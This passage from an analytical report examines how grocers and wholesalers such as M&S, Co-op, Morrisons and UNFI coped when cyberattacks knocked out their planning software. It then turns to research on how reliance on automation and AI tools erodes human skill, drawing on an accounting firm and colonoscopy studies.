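A year later, food was still doing better than clothing. Armstrong (2026) reports in *Marks & Spencer boosted by food growth amid 'onslaught of costs'* that Food sales rose 13.9% to £5.2 billion in the half-year to September 2026. But the company's adjusted profit of £403.2 million was still below its level two years before because clothing was weak, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *M&S Profit Rebounds from Cyberattack but Clothing Drags on Recovery* (2026). Fashions, prices and competitors had changed by then, so it is hard to say how much of clothing's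 weakness still came from the attack.

### Who remembered how to do it

Norman told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that shop staff "had to work in ways that they had not done in 30 years". But the planners' experience of manual work was much more recent, so the Food result is not strong evidence that a firm can go back to such work long after its employees have stopped doing it.

M&S began installing its current forecasting, ordering and allocation system in March 2021 and finished only in the financial year that ended weeks before the attack. The supplier, RELEX, said M&S wanted the system to remove manual interventions for tasks such as weather forecasting and planning promotions. So until recently, M&S employees had presumably been deciding how a hot weekend or a special offer would change sales, and they needed that kind of judgement in May 2025. If the attack had come ten years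 later, many of those people would have left, and their successors might never have adjusted a forecast.

Before RELEX, M&S used a forecasting, ordering and replenishment program called Quantum, which The Grocer described when it was new. The vendor, Quantum Retail, says M&S had relied on another system for two decades before that. M&S's planners therefore had recent practice in correcting software, but probably little in working without it. The older systems were not especially good at avoiding waste either. ESM Magazine reported, before the current system arrived, that M&S's food waste was among the highest in the industry.

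Suppliers also helped them. Greencore's computers were still working, and suppliers have their own view of what will sell. Because M&S sells mostly its own brands, many of its suppliers make products specially for its shops and have a strong interest in keeping them stocked. Philips called M&S "a massive customer" and said Greencore was trying to flood it with products. A maker of national brands that sells to every supermarket might not lend its staff to one of them. Suppliers also could not have helped as much if the same attack had disabled their systems.

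M&S could also afford the disruption. Norman said it had entered the year with £870 million of profit and £425 million on its balance sheet. He thought M&S would have been "kippered", meaning ruined, if the attack had come when he first joined and the company was short of money. The food business alone could probably have gone on for longer than 19 weeks, since it was still roughly breaking even, but staff might have become too exhausted to continue before the money ran out. Shop employees were working extra hours, and Norman said the cybersecurity team was getting three hours' sleep a night or none.

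M&S also had trouble finding enough technicians. Outsourced teams had been running part of its technology remotely, and the company cut off their access after the attack. Replacing them with people in Britain cost £83 million in the first half, on top of the lost trading profit. The direct costs of the incident came to £131.3 million for the full year, mostly for restoring systems. In an emergency, a firm that has outsourced the maintenance of its planning software may therefore have to pay for both manual work and people who can repair the software.

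Norman also told MPs why M&S had no spare set of systems to switch to. He said banks have "back-up on back-up" because they can't risk failing, and guessed that they have three times the cloud computing capacity they need. A retailer cannot really afford that, he said, so it has to rely on its people when the systems are down. He remembered using clipboards when the system that recorded working hours failed. Co-op, another British grocer attacked that spring, had also shut down its systems, in his view probably more radically than M&S.

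Duplicate systems would have been expensive, but Norman's comparison leaves out cheaper protection. M&S could have prepared a simple way to collect new stock counts, even if only for its best-selling products. A saved count would have helped for only a few days, because fresh food sells or expires so quickly.

### More software and automated depots

Nick Folland, the company's general counsel, told MPs that other businesses should make sure they can run on pen and paper for a while. M&S has since announced investment mainly in newer technology and warehouses. It may also be following his advice, since practising manual ordering mostly takes staff time, which would not appear in an investment plan.

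In May 2025 Machin wanted to fit a two-year technology programme into six months. By November the company expected to install a new planning platform for clothing in half the time originally allowed, but he told analysts that "we haven't really accelerated a lot", because recovery had come first. Work on the platform restarted in the second half of the year, along with work on warehouse systems for food.

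M&S never restarted one food program, which had helped to divide products in the depots. Machin called it very old and clunky, and planned to buy a simpler, modern replacement. M&S is not known to have left any other delegated task without its software after the emergency. Elsewhere the company wanted more from automation than before. It said its food ordering system could improve freshness and shelf life beyond pre-attack levels, and it was using AI selectively for decisions about pricing and waste.

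M&S is also automating more of its warehouses. In August 2025 it announced a £340 million food distribution centre at Daventry, due to open in 2029, and it later bought an automated clothing warehouse in Lichfield that should start filling orders in 2027. Norman had told MPs that the attack would bring some spending forward, mainly on rebuilding systems. M&S also wanted the depots because it hopes to double its food sales over the long term and was already renting extra warehouse space to keep up with growth.

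At an industry conference in January 2026, an M&S speaker explained why the company now finds it hard to imagine managing fresh food without software. M&S gives its food shorter dates than competitors do, and cut flowers get only seven days. "To run tight dates requires advanced analytics," the speaker said, according to *Retail Big Show 2026*. This is too strong, because M&S had sold fresh food with far less software than usual for much of the previous summer. It is more convincing to say that short dates are hard to run profitably without analytics. A retailer that planned to allocate food by hand permanently would probably choose products that keep longer, much as the canned food manufacturer reduced its range.

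The same speaker thought the future lay in outsourcing work such as ordering and waste management to experts. That might well reduce waste in normal times, but in another shutdown M&S could lack employees of its own who know how to order its food. Employees may also find it harder to take over by hand in automated buildings. The company's large automated centre at Castle Donington was still offline on 8 July 2025, 11 weeks after M&S announced the attack, while its shops had been receiving food throughout. More of that food will pass through an automated depot once Daventry opens.

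## Three shorter outages: Blue Yonder, Co-op and United Natural Foods

Three other outages between November 2024 and June 2025 were much shorter than the one at Marks & Spencer. An attack on the software supplier Blue Yonder disrupted grocers and coffee shops that relied on its computers. Co-op, a British grocer owned by its members, ran its food ordering without its usual systems for two weeks. United Natural Foods (UNFI), an American wholesaler and the main supplier to Whole Foods, shut down its entire network and took orders by hand for about ten days. All three outages forced employees to take over from the computers in an emergency, but the firms had prepared differently and had different amounts of control over the repairs.

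### Starbucks and Morrisons wait for a supplier

Blue Yonder, which sold Morrisons its ordering system, also runs some clients' programs on its own computers. On 21 November 2024, ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) disrupted this service. The cybersecurity news site teiss reports that Blue Yonder has more than 3,000 clients, including Morrisons, Sainsbury's, Tesco, Starbucks and Renault.

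The attack disrupted staff scheduling and payroll at Starbucks, affecting about 11,000 North American stores, according to ASIS International's *Starbucks, Grocers Revert to Manual Processes After Ransomware Attack*. Some stores wrote schedules with pen and paper and had to calculate payroll manually. ABC News' *Ransomware attack on software supplier disrupts operations for Starbucks and other retailers* reports that the company could process payroll again by the following Tuesday and said the outage had not affected customer service.

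This was a fairly easy test. A store manager knows without a computer who can work on Friday morning, and the company can make up any underpayment a week later, whereas mistakes with fresh food are harder to correct.

Morrisons lost the warehouse management systems for its fresh food and produce. A spokesperson told ITPro (*Blue Yonder ransomware attack disrupts grocery, retail, and hospitality firms*) that Morrisons was using backup systems for these, and that frozen food and goods kept at room temperature were unaffected. Morrisons was still using the backups five days after the attack.

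Even with the backup, Morrisons could not track its stock levels for several days, Tech Monitor reports. Chief executive Rami Baitiéh said this was because the company had to shut down the warehouse system. Suppliers said the outage stopped them from making deliveries. The Stack, quoting The Grocer, reports that Morrisons also warned the convenience shops and other businesses it supplies that availability of some products could fall to 60%.

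Morrisons named only its warehouse systems as affected, so the outage probably didn't test whether its stores could go back to ordering by hand, which would be a much larger job. But it does show that a working ordering system is of limited use if depot staff can't tell what stock they have.

Christmas was less than five weeks away, and Morrisons blamed the attack for slower sales growth over the holiday. Morrisons (2026) listed the incident among the pressures on its earnings that year but gave no separate figure. Its annual revenue was £15.8 billion, or about £1.8 billion in an average six weeks. Each percentage point of growth lost over a six-week Christmas season would therefore have cost at least £18 million in sales, though much less in profit.

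Morrisons kept its underlying earnings before interest, tax and depreciation at £835 million for the full year. But the company also cut its costs by £233 million, which could have hidden a moderate loss from the outage. Comparable sales rose 3.4% the following Christmas, though some of that growth may reflect the weak Christmas before it.

The most worrying risk of renting software this way is that competitors can lose it at the same time. Sainsbury's also had to use contingency plans that week. When one grocer has trouble, its customers can shop at another and its suppliers can sell elsewhere, but both are harder when several grocers are affected at once. The clients had to wait for Blue Yonder to repair its computers, and couldn't send in their own technicians to speed up the work. An anonymous logistics worker, whose firm planned its shipments on software hosted by Blue Yonder, wrote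 on Reddit that "Today's supply chain is not built for this" after days of planning by hand.

A specialist supplier can afford more security experts than most of its clients could, and it can spread the cost of repairs across all its clients. Marks & Spencer, which had to replace its outsourced technicians during an emergency, paid heavily for such help. But a firm that rents its software still has to be able to manage without it while the supplier repairs it.

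### Two weeks at Co-op

Co-op's own technicians deliberately caused most of its disruption while responding to a cyberattack. On Friday 25 April 2025 attackers impersonated an employee, answered some security questions and got the employee's account reset. They began misusing the account about an hour later, which triggered an alert within minutes. Staff spent the weekend locking accounts and restricting remote access.

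The following Thursday they found software inside the network trying to contact the attackers' website. Rob Elsey, Co-op's chief digital information officer, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the defences were blocking the attempts, but with 4,000 website contacts a minute, nobody could guarantee that they would catch every one. Co-op therefore cut off all communication in that part of its network. Its technicians rebuilt about 40 important pieces of equipment and restored service after around 14 days.

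An MP compared this to a doctor cutting off an injured limb to save the body, and Dominic Kendal-Ward, Co-op's general counsel, called it a good analogy. Co-op prevented the attackers from deploying ransomware. Marks & Spencer had taken two days to discover its attackers, and its employees then worked by hand for months. The two attacks may have differed in other ways, but Co-op's early warning probably saved its planners a lot of manual work.

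During the two weeks, Co-op used continuity plans to order food for its stores, including its orders to suppliers. The depots went back to manual processes, which Kendal-Ward said significantly affected efficiency. All the stores stayed open. Neither man told MPs how soon the depots sent out their first deliveries prepared by hand, or what the outage had cost. Co-op had chosen not to insure specifically against such an attack and expected no significant insurance payment.

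Co-op's depots also supply its franchise stores and several independent co-operative societies, so these retailers had fewer goods to sell too, even though their own computers were working. Co-op's wholesale business, which supplies independent shops including those under the Nisa brand, continued normally.

Co-op also had to decide which shops to supply first. In parts of the Highlands and on some islands, it runs what it calls lifeline stores, whose customers have no other shop nearby. Kendal-Ward said Co-op had to consider how to give these stores the right priority, but he did not describe the rule it used.

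Such a rule can be simple and take little from other shops. Suppose a depot can send out only 60% of its usual goods, and lifeline stores normally take 5% of the total. If those stores get their usual deliveries in full, the depot has 55% left for shops that normally take 95%, so those shops get about 58% of their usual deliveries instead of 60%. Employees need only a printed list of the remote stores and their usual orders. Amazon's managers used a similarly crude rule in March 2020, when they sorted goods for their warehouses by category.

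### Procedures on paper, and practice in using them

The committee's chair asked whether Co-op had its paper systems ready. Kendal-Ward replied, "They were there, but it is about how often you test them." He did not say how often Co-op had tested them.

Co-op had practised making decisions. Elsey said its leaders had rehearsed this exact scenario, so the board knew who would take which role. Co-op also paid outside specialists to imitate criminal attacks on its systems. Kendal-Ward thought the most useful preparation had been settling in advance how people would make decisions under pressure, because a firm never knows which part of its systems will fail.

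His preference for general preparation is understandable. A firm with ten important systems could lose any one of them, or any of 45 pairs, and it can't rehearse every combination. But many of those failures would leave employees with the same job. Whether the cause is an attack, a fire or a bad software update, somebody in the depot has to find the milk and put the right amount on each lorry. Rehearsing that job would help in many emergencies.

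Suppose a depot sends out 60,000 cases a day, and employees pick 150 cases an hour when they follow the software's instructions but only 90 when they work from paper. In this invented example, losing the software raises the day's work from 400 hours to about 667, or from 50 eight-hour shifts to about 83. A manager who has practised working from paper on a quiet day will know to call in 33 more people, and may also have found that the printed shelf plan is out of date. If the manager has only read the procedure, both problems will come to light on the first morning of the outage.

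A board exercise would not reveal either problem. Kendal-Ward said Co-op learned a lot about where its main weaknesses were when it returned to paper, and gave the depots as a possible example. A rehearsal in the depots could have taught Co-op some of this earlier.

Elsey doubted that firms should fall back on paper, as Nick Folland of Marks & Spencer had recommended earlier that day. He told the same committee that "relying on paper and pen in today's modern society is unsustainable". He wanted firms to have a second set of systems, separate from the main network, that could keep essential services running in a crisis. Co-op had been looking into this before the attack and was still considering it in July.

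Elsey's second set of systems would cover only critical processes, so it would be smaller than the bank-style duplicates that Archie Norman of Marks & Spencer thought a retailer couldn't afford. A basic program that took orders from shops and printed lists for the depots would cost much less than a copy of every system.

Isolating a second system from the main network makes it safer but harder to keep up to date. If it receives stock figures continuously from the main network, an attacker may be able to reach it through the same connection. If an employee copies the figures across once a night, the system will have only the previous night's figures when an emergency starts, which are little help with fresh food. Employees would also have to practise using the second system, just as they would with paper.

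Folland and Elsey may have been thinking of outages of different lengths. Paper is available on the first morning, before anyone knows which computers are safe. Over several weeks, the extra hours and errors from working on paper add up, and a simple separate system becomes more attractive.

### UNFI takes orders by hand

UNFI supplies about 230,000 products to more than 30,000 shops and other locations from 52 warehouses. It noticed intruders on Thursday 5 June 2025 and shut down its whole network on Friday evening. In a call with investors the following Tuesday, UNFI (2025) said it was shipping again on a limited basis. Chief executive Sandy Douglas wouldn't say what share of normal volume this was, because it changed every day.

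Filling the orders was probably harder than taking them. If each location orders 500 items a week and an employee needs ten seconds to write down each one, the job takes about 42,000 hours a week, or the full-time work of roughly 1,000 of UNFI's 25,600 employees. Workers then have to check that the items are in stock, find them in a warehouse and load them onto the right lorry. On a call in July, finance chief Matteo Tarditi said picking and shipping had been less efficient because the warehouses could use only some of their systems (*United Natural Foods, Inc. Special Call*, 2025).

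UNFI restored its main electronic ordering systems on 16 June, ten days after the shutdown, and its core systems on 26 June. Even then, staff still had to catch up on purchase orders, invoices and payments that the outage had delayed. Co-op's funeral business had a similar backlog because employees who had kept paper records then had to update the computer systems. A firm that counts only the days its systems were down therefore underestimates how long the disruption lasted.

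For UNFI's customers, the best fallback was another wholesaler. Darlings Grocery, a small natural foods shop in Wisconsin, gets about two-thirds of its products from UNFI. Grocery Dive reports that the shop's co-owner, Gilpin Matthews, realised something was wrong when he placed an order on 8 June and got no confirmation. He turned to Mason Brothers, a wholesaler that already supplied his tinned goods but had a smaller organic range. He also had to guess how much to buy, since his customers probably wouldn't want the conventional substitutes once the organic products came back.

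Some other grocers could buy from alternative suppliers. A supermarket in Pennsylvania found a new wholesaler through a trade association and stayed almost fully stocked. Orcas Food Co-op in Washington state already bought from dozens of local producers. LaBonne's Markets in Connecticut ran out of some items after it couldn't place an order with UNFI on 7 June, but it buys most of its groceries from another distributor and had no serious trouble. Some shops tracked deliveries with pen and paper, according to The Record's *United Natural Foods says week-long cyber incident will impact quarterly income* (2025).

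More stock in UNFI's warehouses would not have helped these shops much, because the difficulty was getting goods out. Holding more fresh food there would also have meant more spoilage. Extra stock protects customers from an outage only if it is already in the shops, and Darlings had little cold storage.

### What UNFI's later accounts added

UNFI published an estimate of the damage in July 2025 and fuller accounts later, so readers can check how accurate the first figures were.

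| | July 2025 estimate | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | $350–400 million | about $400 million |
| Reduction in adjusted earnings | $40–50 million | about $50 million |
| Manual work, spoilage and outside experts | about $25 million | about $26 million |
| Total loss before tax and insurance | $65–75 million | about $76 million |

The July figures come from the investor call and UNFI's *United Natural Foods, Inc. Provides Business Update* (2025). UNFI's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to American regulators, gives the later figures for lost sales and extra costs. In its results for the quarter, UNFI (2025) put the reduction in adjusted earnings at about $50 million. The total in the last column adds that reduction to the extra costs. The first estimates were good, but the final figures came out at or just above the top of each range.

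In July, UNFI attributed about $20 million to manual work and spoilage and about $5 million to outside experts. In its annual report, UNFI divided the $26 million differently, charging $15 million against gross profit, where a wholesaler records spoiled and missing goods, and $11 million to operating expenses. If the experts still cost $5 million, only about $6 million of the operating expenses remains for overtime and other extra running costs. UNFI may have counted some overtime in the reduction in adjusted earnings instead. Even so, spoiled and missing stock probably made up most of the $20 million.

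Lost sales did more damage than manual work. UNFI's gross margin that year was 13.3%, so $400 million of sales would normally bring in about $53 million before running costs. Its adjusted earnings fell by almost as much, which suggests it saved very little by shipping less. It still had to pay rent and wages, and many employees were working longer hours.

Marks & Spencer's food business could send its own shops too many sandwiches and accept the loss. A wholesaler can't do this, because its customers pay for what they receive and may refuse goods they didn't order.

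The figures can also be used to roughly answer the question Douglas declined to answer. Without the attack, UNFI would have sold about $8.1 billion over the 13 weeks, or $89 million a day. The $400 million loss equalled about four and a half days of normal sales. If it all fell in the first ten days, UNFI shipped about 55% of its normal volume on average during that time. If it was spread over the 20 days until the core systems returned, the average was about 78%. Shipments in the first days may have been lower than either figure, particularly if shops placed extra orders afterwards to refill their shelves.

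UNFI could not have gone on like this indefinitely. The outage cost it about $3.8 million a day over the 20 days, about $2.2 million more than it would have earned per day in a normal year before interest, tax and depreciation. On its June call, UNFI reported nearly $1.5 billion in cash and available credit for the quarter that had ended in early May, enough to cover that gap for more than a year. Its customers would probably have left long before then. They had already found other wholesalers, and after buying from them for several months, they would have had less reason to come back.

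UNFI showed little sign of lasting harm from the attack. One new customer joined about 60 days late. According to The Shelby Report (2026), UNFI made a profit of $84 million in the year to 1 August 2026, after a loss of $118 million the year before, and its deliveries had become more complete and more punctual. Sales fell 2% over the year, but UNFI had also closed warehouses and deliberately given up some business. UNFI (2026) attributed part of a fall in operating expenses that spring to insurance proceeds, some of which were probably compensation for the attack.

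### Separate systems, rehearsals and shared suppliers

Separating systems has the strongest evidence of the precautions these firms took, because parts of the same firm fared differently in the same attack. At Co-op, the online shop, card payments and the Nisa wholesale business kept working while the food depots did not, which Kendal-Ward attributed to the way Co-op had divided its network. Frozen and room-temperature goods at Morrisons were also unaffected, presumably because Morrisons managed them on other systems. In both cases, employees had to do by hand only part of the work normally left to software, much as planners in 2020 could concentrate on the products whose forecasts had failed.

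UNFI is moving its warehouses onto a single platform for warehouse management and supply chain work, which should make them cheaper to run and easier to compare than they are on separate platforms. During the outage, Douglas said that what the company could ship depended on the technology platform, because some platforms had recovered further than others. Once all the warehouses share a platform, a fault in it could affect them all, and they might all have to wait for the same repair.

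The effect of rehearsals is harder to judge. Co-op had practised for this exact scenario and took about two weeks to restore service. UNFI, which tests its cybersecurity procedures with tabletop exercises, restored electronic ordering in ten days and its core systems in 20. The attacks and the businesses differed too much for a fair comparison, but the recovery times don't suggest that rehearsals shorten outages. Practice in the depots would be more likely to improve the manual work itself, but neither firm has published the figures that would show this, such as cases picked per hour before and during the outage.

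Attackers got into Co-op's and UNFI's systems even though the companies owned or ran the software. But that control let the two companies decide when to disconnect their systems and what to repair first, while Morrisons had to wait for its supplier.

Like Morrisons, the shops that UNFI served depended on a company whose computers they couldn't repair. They coped better when they could find another wholesaler, which worked because the other wholesalers' systems were still running. If UNFI and those wholesalers had all rented their warehouse software from one supplier, and the attack had been on that supplier, the shops might have had nowhere else to go. A firm that lists its alternative suppliers should also find out whose software they use.

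| Outage | Duration | Who ran the failed software | Paper procedures and testing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Yonder: Starbucks | Payroll back within 5 days | Blue Yonder | Stores used pen and paper; testing not known | Not known |
| Blue Yonder: Morrisons | At least 5 days on backup systems | Blue Yonder | Backup systems existed; testing not known | Slower Christmas sales growth; no separate figure |
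| Co-op | About 2 weeks | Co-op | Paper procedures existed; leaders had rehearsed an attack, but how often depots had practised is not known | No figure given to MPs |
| UNFI | 10 days for ordering, 20 for core systems | UNFI | Continuity plans existed; cybersecurity exercises held, but practice in manual shipping not known | About $400 million in sales; about $76 million before tax and insurance |

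## How a firm loses the skill: a company that withdrew its software, and the job cuts of 2026

In the outages of 2024 and 2025, employees who took over from the computers worked slowly and without good figures, but most knew roughly what to do. A firm is in a worse position if its staff have forgotten the work or never learned it. Skill erosion, the loss of the ability to do a task because software does it, is hard to detect while the software works because nobody needs the skill.

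The most detailed case comes from accounting. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is a study of a company that switched off a program that worked well, then found that its staff could not do the program's job. The case did not involve ordering stock, but it is a rare documented example of a company choosing to take work back from software.

### A tax report at the push of a button

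The company, which the researchers call AccComp, is based in Northern Europe and has nearly 1,000 employees. One of its departments keeps the accounts of other businesses, including energy companies with a lot of equipment. Buildings, vehicles and machines lose value as they age, and accountants record the loss each year as depreciation. In AccComp's country, company accounts and tax follow different rules, so accountants have to calculate depreciation twice and track the difference.

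Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000 and writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts for ten years, while the tax rules allow it to deduct 25% of the remaining value each year. The tax deduction exceeds the write-off by €15,000 in the first year and €8,750 in the second, for a total difference of €23,750. In the fifth year the deduction falls below the write-off, and the total difference starts to shrink. An accountant who fails to record the difference for the first two years on 200 such machines leaves €4.75 million unexplained.

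In 2008 AccComp bought a program that did all this. The accountants entered each item's price and chose a method of depreciation. The program produced both sets of figures, a report laid out like the tax office's form, and answers to questions that officials were likely to ask. Sue, an accountant with 15 years at the company (all names are pseudonyms), said that "you didn't have to think about anything at all". The frequent errors stopped, and so did most of the resulting correspondence with the tax office.

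In 2015 managers replaced this program and the main accounting system with a standard system for the whole company. They wanted uniform software and had no complaint about the old program's results. The new system had no special functions for these assets, so the accountants went back to doing much of the work in Excel. The managers had not realised how heavily the accountants relied on the old program.

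### The step nobody knew about

The researchers found the case by accident in November 2016, while interviewing AccComp's staff about automation in general. Three experienced accountants said they were struggling to do this work without the program. In all, the researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people, including two at the company that sold the program.

Sue had done the work by hand before 2008 but was no longer sure how to do it. Amy and Mary had started around the time the company adopted the program and had never learned the harder parts. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), the team's earlier paper, also distinguishes an accountant who had lost a skill from one who had never had it.

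The most damaging gap was that none of the accountants knew the old program automatically recorded the running difference between the two sets of depreciation figures, or that anyone had to record it. So they did not ask for this feature when they listed what they wanted in the new system. In the earlier paper, Sue says someone had left it out as a "luxury feature" without understanding what it was for. Some months after the change, clients and the tax office began asking why the balance sheets did not match. One client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures at all.

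AccComp's one precaution had been to make a single accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules, attending outside courses and teaching the others. That accountant disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards.

Only four of the people interviewed had lost skills themselves, and they were recalling changes over years. Nobody had tested them before the program was introduced or after it was withdrawn. Some of their unhappiness must also have come from the extra work. Sue used to handle these assets alongside ordinary accounting, but after the withdrawal they took up most of her time. She would probably have resented that even if she had remembered every rule. The missing entries are stronger evidence than anyone's memories, because outsiders noticed the errors they left in the accounts.

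### Why the loss went unnoticed

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill as a loop. People can make a tedious task easier by practising it, which takes a long time, or by giving it to software, which helps at once. When the software does the task well, people stop paying attention to it. Their skill fades, which makes the task harder to do by hand than it was originally and gives them even more reason to leave it to the software.

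The accountants at AccComp became less attentive. They stopped following how the program reached its figures and stopped checking its reports, although they were legally responsible for those reports. Mary pasted the program's prepared answers into her replies to the tax office. Amy often stopped listening during training on new tax rules, because the vendor would build the rules into the program anyway.

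A second loop involved the managers. The department was getting more done with the same staff and nothing was visibly going wrong, so they encouraged the accountants to attend courses but saw no reason to require it. They also never assessed the accountants' knowledge. Carol, who headed the department and knew the rules well, discovered the problem when she asked an accountant where some figures in a tax report came from and the accountant answered that they came from the program's report.

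The accountants could have learned from the program, which had a function that displayed the reasoning behind each calculation, but they rarely used it. The researchers think the function may have encouraged them to rely on the program, because they knew they could look up an explanation if they needed one. A firm that chooses planning software because it can explain its forecasts may therefore be less protected against losing the skill than it expects, unless someone is required to read the explanations.

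The interviews clearly show people checking less and learning less. They give weaker support to the last step of this account, in which lost skill makes people rely on the software more, because the accountants seem to have relied on it almost completely from early on. The researchers drew the loops after the interviews to fit what they had heard. They then showed them to other professional accountants, who found them useful and relevant, but this tests only whether the idea is plausible, not whether it is correct. The study also can't establish how many months or years the skill takes to fade.

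### Two years to relearn

AccComp first had to buy help from the company whose program it had just abandoned. That company's consultants used a spreadsheet to trace the missing differences and produced correct tax reports. According to one accountant, this saved AccComp from penalties.

The accountants then taught themselves, partly from the old program. They could still open it offline to look at past reports, so they calculated the same figures by hand and compared the results. They also copied its tax form into Excel to work out its logic. They read the manual and the law, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret it. AccComp ran workshops on example cases, had the accountants write down the procedures, and sent them on courses at the Chamber of Commerce, which were now compulsory.

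By the middle of 2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving. Mary said she no longer had to keep looking things up. The studies give no figure for what this cost in consultants' fees, courses and working hours.

The firm tried to add some automation to the new system for the repetitive parts of the work, while expecting the accountants to understand the rest. In the earlier paper, the accounting manager said that he could never undervalue know-how, but also that profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that "automation is the way to go". In *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024), Rinta-Kahila adds that the manager still considered the old software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught his team off guard. By then AccComp had shown that it could manage without the program, but he would still have preferred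 to have it.

### From tax forms to stock orders

The hidden step is the part of this case most relevant to planning. Tesco's ordering software corrected raw sales by adding lost sales. A planner who took over from the software and averaged only the raw sales would order too little of the products that had been selling out. Like AccComp's accountants, the planner might not know that the software had made the correction.

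Planners would have much less time to find such a mistake, because a grocer has to send out the next day's food, whereas AccComp's clients waited months for correct figures. The grocer might also find it harder to buy help. Blue Yonder had thousands of other clients to attend to when its computers failed, while AccComp's vendor had no emergency of its own.

Accounting also has correct answers. The accountants could compare their results with the old reports, look up the law or take a course, and the tax office would eventually tell them if they were wrong. Planners can't look up next week's demand for barbecue charcoal, but they can check their decisions more often. With a product ordered every week, they get 52 chances a year to compare the order with what customers bought, while accountants may get only one chance a year to check a tax report. Planners could therefore probably relearn ordinary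 ordering faster than the accountants relearned depreciation. They would learn much more slowly about events that happen once in several years, such as a chip shortage.

Recovering the skill would also solve less of the problem for a large retailer. AccComp's department could do its job once a few people understood a difficult calculation. Amazon would still have far too few people to manage the range of products it sells, even if it retrained all its former buyers.

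### The hardest cases and the least practice

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the underlying problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and other systems that people supervise. She argued that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the machinery and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than routine running, because something unusual is happening, but the operator now gets hardly any practice. Watching is also difficult, because people cannot stay properly attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little changes.

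Suppose a buyer makes 2,000 ordering decisions a week, of which 40 are unusual. A program takes over the routine ones, and a better version later takes over 30 of the unusual ones, leaving the buyer with the ten hardest. The buyer now gets practice on ten decisions a week instead of 2,000, and none of the ten shows what an ordinary week looks like. By this argument, the more reliable the program is, the less prepared people are when it fails. AccComp's accountants trusted their program because it almost never made a mistake.

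Routine work may not teach much, though. A buyer who has ordered milk every day for five years probably learns little from the next order, and might learn more by spending the time with suppliers, as the car-parts merchants seem to have done. But during an outage the firm would still need someone who could work out order quantities for every shop.

### Experienced doctors with the AI switched off

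Medical records can sometimes show how much skill people lose, which interviews cannot measure. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious places on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

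Before the centres had the tool, doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. After the centres introduced it, doctors found at least one in 145 of 648 examinations done with the tool switched off, or 22.4%, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years' experience on average.

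The study's weakness is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objects that they had no record of how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how many growths they find. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

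The results with the tool switched on are also puzzling, because doctors using it found adenomas or cancers in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any AI. The study cannot show whether the later patients had fewer growths or the doctors had become so much worse that the tool offset only about half of the loss.

If the decline was real, the doctors probably hadn't forgotten their skill, because three months is very little time to lose what was built up over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the tool was off. People might recover from that much faster than AccComp's accountants recovered their knowledge of the tax rules. A planner who barely looks at orders because the software is usually right may start concentrating again on the first morning of an outage.

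Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the effect. He also worked on a Norwegian trial that did not find it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool.

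| Share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first period to the last in either group. The less experienced doctors had done better with the tool but showed no lasting improvement. The trial could still have missed a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall to about 23%, a rise to about 31%, or anything in between. The trial also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, which an inattentive doctor is most likely to miss, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last period.

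The medical evidence is therefore mixed. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on AI in diagnosis and concluded that it does not establish how large or lasting such harm is. Nor does the medical evidence justify applying the six-point figure from the Polish study to buyers or planners, whose work depends less on spotting something on a screen.

### Planners who are never hired

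Bainbridge noticed that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. Amy and Mary belonged to a later generation at AccComp, but they worked there and could take a course. A firm that stops hiring beginners will not have employees like them to train.

DIGIT's *Gartner* (2026), a news report, covers a survey of 303 supply chain leaders in North America, Western Europe, Asia-Pacific and Latin America, which the advisory company Gartner ran between 5 May and 11 June 2026. Nearly half had reduced their workforce over the previous two years, by an average of 10.5%, mainly because of AI. The survey also found that 66% said the cuts fell mainly on entry-level jobs, more than double the share reporting cuts at other levels. The 66% presumably refers to organisations that had made cuts, since most had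 not.

All the organisations in the survey already used AI to some degree, so the results do not describe supply chains in general. The survey did not compare them with firms that did not use AI, some of which may have cut as many jobs because of weak sales or high costs. Managers may also prefer to attribute cuts to AI because it sounds more forward-looking than a shortage of money. Gartner has an interest in the findings because it advises firms on buying this technology and reorganising their staff around it. A supply chain workforce can also include many people who do no planning, so the survey does not show how many of the lost jobs were in planning.

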